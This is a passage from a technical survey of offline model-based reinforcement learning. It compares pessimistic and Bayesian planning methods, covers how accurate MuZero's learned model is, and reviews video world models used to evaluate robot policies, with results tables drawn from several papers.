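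Ensembles work reasonably well on the standard benchmarks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between ensemble disagreement and prediction error on half-cheetah data. But a good average correlation doesn't rule out cases where the models agree and are wrong, and optimizing a plan tends to find those cases.

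### States at the edge of reach

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) question whether model errors were the main problem. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. Without model error there is no uncertainty, so every penalty based on uncertainty becomes zero and the penalised methods become identical. If model error were the only obstacle, these methods should have performed better than before.

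The table compares MOBILE, the strongest of these methods at the time, with RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. "Replay" data contain everything a policy did during training.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | 72 | 72 | 75 | 77 |
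| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108 | 85 | 102 | 109 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| Hopper, replay | 104 | 72 | 103 | 101 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
| Walker2d, medium | 88 | 7 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker2d, replay | 90 | 8 | 83 | 86 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115 | 8 | 116 | 104 |

The cause lies in how these agents learn values from short rollouts. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates its estimate $Q$ of the value of taking an action and then following its policy:

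$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

Each update changes the value estimate at $s$ using the estimate at the next state $s'$. Some states can occur only at the last step of a $k$-step rollout, because no policy can reach them from a recorded state in fewer than $k$ steps. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. The agent uses their values in its updates but never updates them, so an accidental overestimate is never corrected. Policy improvement then favours actions that lead to the overestimated states, and each round of updates spreads the overestimate to earlier states.

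Sims and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment where a point moves in a plane, the agent knows the true dynamics, and rollouts last 10 steps instead of the full 30. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved the point to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned the task.

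Sims and colleagues examined the rewards the agent collected in the learned model on the benchmark. These rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to explain the exploding values, but they stayed below 10 and weren't higher than the true rewards. Sims and colleagues conclude that the usual uncertainty penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertainty is high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie.

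The estimation policy $\pi_b$ can also shape the plan independently of the transition model. Rollouts start from recorded states, so $\pi_b$ determines which states are at the edge, even when the model is perfect.

RAVL trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates disagree most at states where the agent has never trained them, so using the lowest one penalizes those states. This is still pessimism, but applied to values instead of transitions. Sims and colleagues also point out that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate. With less accurate models, an agent may need penalties on both values and transitions.

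### Planning over many models

Ni and colleagues reject the penalty. A log is compatible with many transition models, and a pessimistic agent in effect plans for one of the worst. Their agent instead maximises its average return over the plausible models, weighted by how probable each is given the data. The policy has a memory, so it can learn during use which model fits and adapt, an advantage that would be lost by planning once on the average model.

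Their illustration has two slot machines and 100 plays. The log covers only machine A, which pays half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays A and wins about 50 times. Another agent tries B ten times, then stays with B if it paid more than five times and otherwise returns to A. If B pays 90% of the time, this second agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the first. If B pays 10% of the time, it wins about 46 times, 4 fewer than the first.

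For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which uses 100 networks as its collection of plausible models. Each rollout follows a single network from start to finish, because the policy could learn nothing about which model it was in if the model changed at every step. Dropping the penalty brings back the danger of overestimated values, and their answer is to make rollouts long. A rollout of $H$ steps estimates the value of its starting point as

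$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j} + \gamma^H\,Q(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)),$$

where $\hat r_j$ and $\hat s_H$ are rewards and the last state from the model. (The agent's memory is left out here.) At $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate $Q$ at the end has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Long rollouts thus replace reliance on untrained values with reliance on the model.

This helps only if the model stays accurate, so NEUBAY stops a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already used uncertainty to set rollout lengths. Ni and colleagues also normalise the signals inside each network, which keeps predicted states from growing out of bounds. The 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths is typically between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task.

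Stopping rollouts early, at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded pairs exceed, lowered the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5 and made value estimates far too high. This fits the explanation by Sims and colleagues, and it shows that NEUBAY still depends on its uncertainty estimates, even though it doesn't subtract them from the reward.

The memory mattered less on these tasks. An agent without memory scored 75.8 on the same D4RL tasks, and on NeoRL, a similar benchmark, it scored 66.8, slightly above the full version's 64.7. The long rollouts seem to account for more of the performance on these tasks than the adaptation that motivates the method.

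### Where caution still wins

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with a dozen cautious model-based methods published between 2020 and 2026, and with several methods that use no model. The table gives average scores and includes the best cautious model-based method for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
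| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

MOPO scored 70.3 on the first benchmark, so cautious methods have improved a good deal since 2020. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, but only 3 of these leads were statistically significant.

The policy that collected the data largely determines which approach does better. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from middling policies with fairly varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The problem is clearest on the hopper's "medium" data, which come from a single partly trained policy. NEUBAY scored 54.2 on them, while the best cautious method scored 110.8. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8.

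However, a penalty doesn't always help. Across the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest lowered the average score to 57.4. In the mazes, every penalty that Ni and colleagues added to NEUBAY made it perform worse, although the best method there is also cautious.

Defenders of pessimism can accept much of this. A well-run plant or a hospital with fixed treatment rules produces narrow data, and pessimism does best on such data because a penalised planner can work with single-policy coverage. It is also hard to attribute Kidambi and colleagues' observation that planning without pessimism deteriorates to edge-of-reach states alone, since *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL as a method that isn't meant to need severely shortened rollouts.

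The stronger reply is that the average is over models that no evidence supports, because for a state-action pair with no data, the spread of an ensemble reflects how its networks were built and initialised. A plan with a good average can still do very badly in the actual environment, where a valid penalty would give a guarantee. The slot-machine argument also depends on being allowed to try machine B, and if B is an untested treatment, each of the ten trials exposes a patient to it. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Their approach suits an agent that is allowed to experiment a little in use, which relaxes the assumption that no new data are available.

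The benchmark comparison also relaxes the restriction to a fixed data set. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each data set, according to how well the finished policy performed in the real environment. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Someone who has only a log can't choose settings this way, so the published scores probably overstate what either approach would achieve from a fixed data set. Ni and colleagues propose choosing the settings by testing policies on the ensemble instead, but they haven't yet done so.

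## Tests on trained world models

A benchmark score measures the performance of the final policy, not the accuracy of the world model used to produce it. Some experiments measure that accuracy directly by using the trained model to predict the returns of policies that did not collect its data, then comparing the predictions with those policies' actual returns in the environment.

### MuZero and unlikely actions

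MuZero's training should bring its model close to value equivalence for the policies in its data. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether this accuracy extends to other policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they ran the same $h$ actions in the environment and in the model, and measured the error

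$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k}\right|,$$

where $r$ are the real rewards and $\hat r$ the predicted ones.

MuZero's model had small errors over a few steps even late in training, but the errors grew with the horizon. They grew even for the agent's own policy and within the number of steps used to train the model (10 in the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout). So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

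He et al. then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error, in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

This result alone doesn't prove that the collecting policy is responsible. A trained agent avoids actions that topple the pole or crash the spacecraft, and those events may be hard to predict whatever data the model is trained on. A second experiment largely answers this objection. He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used every saved model to evaluate the policies from all the other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. If some policies were just harder to predict, they would have been harder for every model. The policies evaluated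 with a given model also started from the same states, so the comparison isolates the effect of the policy fairly well.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models had large errors on later, better policies. This limits planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that gives that policy the wrong value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over five steps.

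### Searching with and without the policy prior

MuZero nevertheless played very well, and part of the explanation lies in how it searches. At each point in its search tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $z$ is the model's compressed state, $Q$ is the current estimate of an action's value, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The policy prior $\pi_\theta$ is a network that learns to imitate the search's final choices, and $c$ is about 1.25 in small searches. Suppose the search has made 16 tries from a state, none of them with action $a$. If the prior gives $a$ a probability of 0.5, its bonus is $1.25 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$. If the prior gives it 0.01, the bonus is 0.05, and the search tries $a$ only if the estimated value of $a$ is already competitive.

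To find out what the prior contributes, He and colleagues ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform one, on both the learned model and the true one. They also replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts in the model, so that a good value network couldn't compensate for a poor model.

With the uniform prior, search on the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than search on the true model. With the learned prior and enough simulations, search on the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was small compared with that from the true model. In Breakout it never did better than the prior alone.

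A good prior makes any search more efficient, even on a perfect model. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more on the learned model than on the true one, and additional simulations did not quickly make up the loss. He et al. suspected that the prior also keeps the search away from the model's errors. When they checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the search with the learned prior stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured, and the model's value errors along its simulated trajectories were smaller.

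The prior imitates the policy that collects the data, so it favours actions for which the model has evidence. This effect resembles pessimism, although the agent never estimates its uncertainty. It also shares pessimism's drawback of steering the search away from unfamiliar actions that might be better. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer representation of values and policies, and less by supporting planning far beyond the current policy. They tested only deterministic tasks, and caution that models trained with additional losses may behave differently.

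### Noisy robot policies in a video model

Researchers now evaluate robot policies in world models that generate video, because trials on physical robots are slow and expensive. The policy acts in the generated video, and a judge decides from the video whether the robot completed its task.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) built such a test, called WorldGym, in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They trained a video model on recordings from nine kinds of robots and on data from LIBERO, a robot simulator. Some of the LIBERO data came from OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions. They evaluated OpenVLA in the video model, both unchanged and with random noise added to its actions. They used GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, to judge success from selected frames, and took the true success rates from the simulator.

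| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model underestimated the policy that had supplied part of its data and overestimated all three noisy versions. It still ranked the noisy versions correctly, but the standard errors of their predicted rates are about 0.15, so the order could be partly chance.

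Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to predict false successes when the actions are unfamiliar. The design partly supports this, because the noise changes the policy while the robot, tasks and simulator stay the same. But the noise also makes the policies very bad, and when the true success rate is close to zero, nearly any error is an overestimate. Testing an unfamiliar policy that usually succeeds would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of poor quality. Poor quality alone can't explain all the results, since the model's estimate for a policy with a true rate of 0.09 was much higher than its estimate for OpenVLA on the long tasks, where the true rate was 0.47.

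The judge, GPT-4o, is a less likely source of the invented successes because it seldom mistook a failure for a success on real recordings. Generated videos may be harder to judge, however.

Quevedo and colleagues moved the gripper in one direction at a time, in sequences absent from the training data, and the generated arm followed these actions closely. The model was less accurate with objects, which sometimes disappeared or turned into something else when the robot handled them.

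### Objects that rise after a missed grasp

Most robot data sets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a model is trained on many examples of grasped objects rising and few of grippers closing on nothing. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting error, in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway in the generated video. A planner exploits this kind of error because it makes a bad action look good.

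Li and colleagues first trained a video model on 2,232 hours of robot data from four collections. It receives each action as a rendered image of where the robot will be. They then trained it further on altered actions, in four steps:

1. Take a recorded movement, shift its end point, and compute joint movements that lead there.
2. Generate several videos of what would happen.
3. Score each video with a second network, which has learned from human labels to recognise defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction.
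4. Adjust the video model to make high-scoring videos more likely.

Nobody has to carry out the altered actions to produce a real video for comparison, because a person can see that an object shouldn't rise without support. For recorded actions, the score also rewards similarity to the real video.

The test used 160 altered movements from 54 tasks. Three people looked for defects in the videos without knowing which model had made each one, and a defect counted if at least two of them saw it. The table also includes a score for how closely the gripper followed the intended path, where 1 is a perfect match.

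| Model | Path score | Object defects | Interaction defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue before the further training | 0.874 | 31.9% | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue after it | 0.883 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.782 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| DreamDojo | 0.641 | 12.5% | 16.3% |

Before the further training, DreamTrue already moved the gripper along nearly the right path, yet almost half of its videos showed an implausible interaction. Accurate arm movement is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts the outcome of a task. The first two rows isolate the effect of the further training well, since both versions start from the same model. GE-Sim 2.0 had nearly as few defects without this procedure, so there must be other ways to avoid them. The test also measures whether a video looks plausible, not whether it matches what would really happen. For example, a video in which the gripper narrowly misses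 can look plausible even when the real grasp would have succeeded.

In a second test, where the true outcomes were known, four robot policies attempted three two-armed tasks in a simulator, and 96 of the 240 runs succeeded. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded actions in DreamTrue and in Ctrl-World, the model trained on expert demonstrations, and people judged the resulting videos.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
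|---|---|---|
| False successes among 144 failed runs | 26 | 12 |
| Missed successes among 96 successful runs | 13 | 11 |
| Average bias of the success rate, percentage points | +5.4 | +0.4 |
| Average absolute error of the success rate, percentage points | 12.9 | 7.1 |

DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its 12 false successes and 11 missed successes almost cancel. They would not cancel for a planner, which searches for actions that seem to succeed in the model and so tends to find the false successes. About 8% of the failed runs looked successful in DreamTrue, compared with 18% in Ctrl-World.

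This comparison can't show how much the altered actions contributed to the improvement, because DreamTrue and Ctrl-World are different models and Li and colleagues report no such count for DreamTrue before the further training. The replayed actions also came from policies that received the simulator's images. In use, a policy would respond to the generated images, and an early error could change all its later actions.

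### Closing the loop

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *GigaWorld-1*. The policy sees a generated image and chooses an action, the video model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The four tasks were putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. They compared the success rates in the video model with the success rates on physical robots.

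Models submitted to a public competition often overestimated success, because their videos looked convincing even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones, but Ma and colleagues still list optimism about failures that depend on contact as an unsolved problem. About half of the benchmark's data came from human operators and half from policy runs, including failed ones. The test held out whole episodes, so the layouts were new to the model, but policies from the same family as those tested had supplied part of the benchmark data. It is therefore a weaker test of unfamiliar policies than Quevedo and colleagues' test with added noise.

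Ma and colleagues attribute reliable evaluation to several design choices, but they tested these by measuring video quality, not by counting false successes. The best supported choice is how actions enter the model. They fed actions to the same small video model in different ways and scored how accurately the arm in the generated video followed its recorded path. The score was 0.16 without any action input. It was still 0.16 when actions entered through an attention layer, as text instructions often do, so the model made almost no use of them. The score rose to 0.35 when the actions were supplied as images aligned with the video frames.

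Ma and colleagues have weaker evidence about training data. They report that adding general videos of physical events to their own robot recordings gave the best average over seven quality measures. Nearly all of the gain came from photometric consistency, which measures how stable a video's textures are. In their analysis of the competition entries, this measure correlated negatively with human ratings of whether a video predicted the right outcome, since a frozen picture scores well on it. Without this measure, the average falls slightly when the physical videos are added, from 0.619 to 0.612, and to 0.589 with recordings from another kind of robot.

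### When a correct ranking is enough

If a laboratory has five finished policies and wants to put the best one on its robot, the model only has to rank them correctly. Let $b(\pi) = J(\pi,\hat P) - J(\pi,P)$ be the model's error about a policy. The model wrongly prefers $\pi$ to a better policy $\pi'$ only if

$$b(\pi) - b(\pi') > J(\pi',P) - J(\pi,P).$$

An error in estimated value that is the same for every policy does not affect how the policies are ranked, however large it is. The ranking suffers when the errors differ between policies by more than the policies' true values do.

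Quevedo and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. Averaged equally over the four task groups, unchanged OpenVLA has a success rate of 0.665, and the model predicts 0.423, which is 0.24 too low. With the least noise, the policy's success rate is 0.09, and the model predicts 0.50, which is 0.41 too high. The model ranks the noisy policy above the original because its two errors differ by 0.65, more than the 0.575 difference between the true rates. Given the standard errors, a repetition might reverse this order. Still, a model that ranks the noisy policies correctly against each other may not rank them correctly against the original policy, whose behavior is closer to the model's training data.

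A planner faces this problem constantly because it compares familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. It also considers far more than five candidates, so even a rare, large overestimate can determine its choice. Planning would require a correct ranking of all the policies the search might reach.

Reported rank correlations usually cover much less than that. DreamTrue's was 0.94 over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting. A model can get part of this correlation by predicting lower success on harder tasks, without distinguishing between policies. Each task and setting had only four policies, each run ten times. A success rate of 0.4 measured over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.15.

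A model's predicted values must be correct when a decision compares them with something outside the model. Someone who will use a robot only if it succeeds at least 40% of the time would accept a policy with a predicted success rate of 50%, even if it actually succeeds 9% of the time. Correct values also matter because planning weighs immediate rewards against predicted future values. In the machine example, an owner who estimates that 20% of services work and one who estimates 40% both rank a good machine above a worn one. They make different plans because servicing gives up a reward of 4 today, which is worthwhile only if the future gain is large enough.

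### Predicting the expert instead of the action

A policy can also shape a model by making the action almost redundant. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, consider data from an expert who nearly always does the same thing in a given state. Averaged over the expert's choices, the probability of the next state is

$$P^{\pi_b}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

A model fitted to such data may learn

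$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) \approx P^{\pi_b}(s' \mid s).$$

The action appears only on the left-hand side, so the model predicts what usually happens next under the expert's policy, whatever action it is given.

The training data may do little to prevent this. Suppose the next state is $s' = s + a$, and the expert acts by $a = -0.5s$ plus a random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. A model that ignores the action and predicts $s' = 0.5s$ has an average squared error of 0.0001 on the expert's data. But in state 1, the action $+0.5$ leads to 1.5, while the model predicts 0.5. Without the random variation, this model would fit the expert's data as well as the true one.

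The confounded models failed because they lacked information that the collecting policy had used, but this failure can occur even when the state is complete and the model class contains the true model. Data on varied actions in the same states would make the true model fit clearly better.

To look for the problem in trained models, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with other actions $a'$ from a set $A'$, and measured how much the model's prediction changed:

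$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|A'|}\sum_{a' \in A'} \big\|\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a')\big\|,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of the prediction. They did this in four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a peg and moving a cube. Sensitivity was lower in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. In the block task, for example, an expert far from the block almost always moves towards it.

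Nam and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong. Actions may actually matter less in some places, such as against a wall, and the measure does not include the action's true effect. Nam and colleagues also vary the state within one expert's data and do not compare experts with broader policies. Their results fit the explanation but do not show that narrow data caused the lower sensitivity. Ghosh's experiments come closer to a causal test because they varied the randomness of the collecting policy, though this also changed which states the policy reached.

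### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

AnyGoal is a set of eight new tasks built from those four. The physics stays the same, and each state and action is within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations are rare. In one task, Avoid-T, the agent has to move around the block instead of pushing it. Half of the tasks involve only free movement, and the others require contact with an object.

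Nam and colleagues trained five world models that work from images and three simpler models that receive the true positions of all objects. All eight learned only from the original tasks. The planner tried 25-step action sequences on each model and carried out the best one in full before planning again. The tests used three random seeds.

The models given true positions planned at least as well as before on the four free-movement tasks. On the contact tasks, they planned worse, and their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original tasks. During contact, an action's effect depends on the exact arrangement of gripper and object, so experience with other arrangements is less useful.

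The models that succeeded at free movement had learned from the same narrow expert data but could still plan for a new goal, which is evidence against the broadest version of the argument. Image-based models lost more performance, and some failed even at free movement. A new combination of positions can also produce an image unfamiliar to these models, so they can make errors in recognising the state as well as in predicting how it changes.

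In the two-room task, only the agent's position changes, so the new task contains no unfamiliar images. Prediction errors fell in every model family, yet the image-based models planned worse, while those given true positions planned as well as before. Nam and colleagues suggest that the compressed representations distort the distances or action effects that the planner relies on.

The design excludes new objects and new physical rules, so its results are much easier to interpret than those of a test in a different environment. Task difficulty still varies, because a new goal changes both the combinations the agent meets and the precision it needs. Either change could lower planning success on a contact task. The rise in prediction error is better evidence of poor generalisation, but some contacts may be hard to predict even with plenty of data.

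Nam and colleagues also say that narrow data would be enough if each part of the next state depended on only a few parts of the current state and action, because the data would then have to cover only the combinations of those few inputs. For example, a gripper with 10 possible positions and 4 actions and a block with 10 possible positions have 400 combinations in total. But as long as the gripper doesn't touch the block, its next position depends only on its own position and the action, which leaves 40 combinations. If an expert tries all 40 in the course of a block-pushing task, the data are enough to predict the gripper's free movement anywhere. The model still has to learn that the block's position is irrelevant to this movement, and if the expert's actions always depend on where the block is, the data may not be enough to show this.
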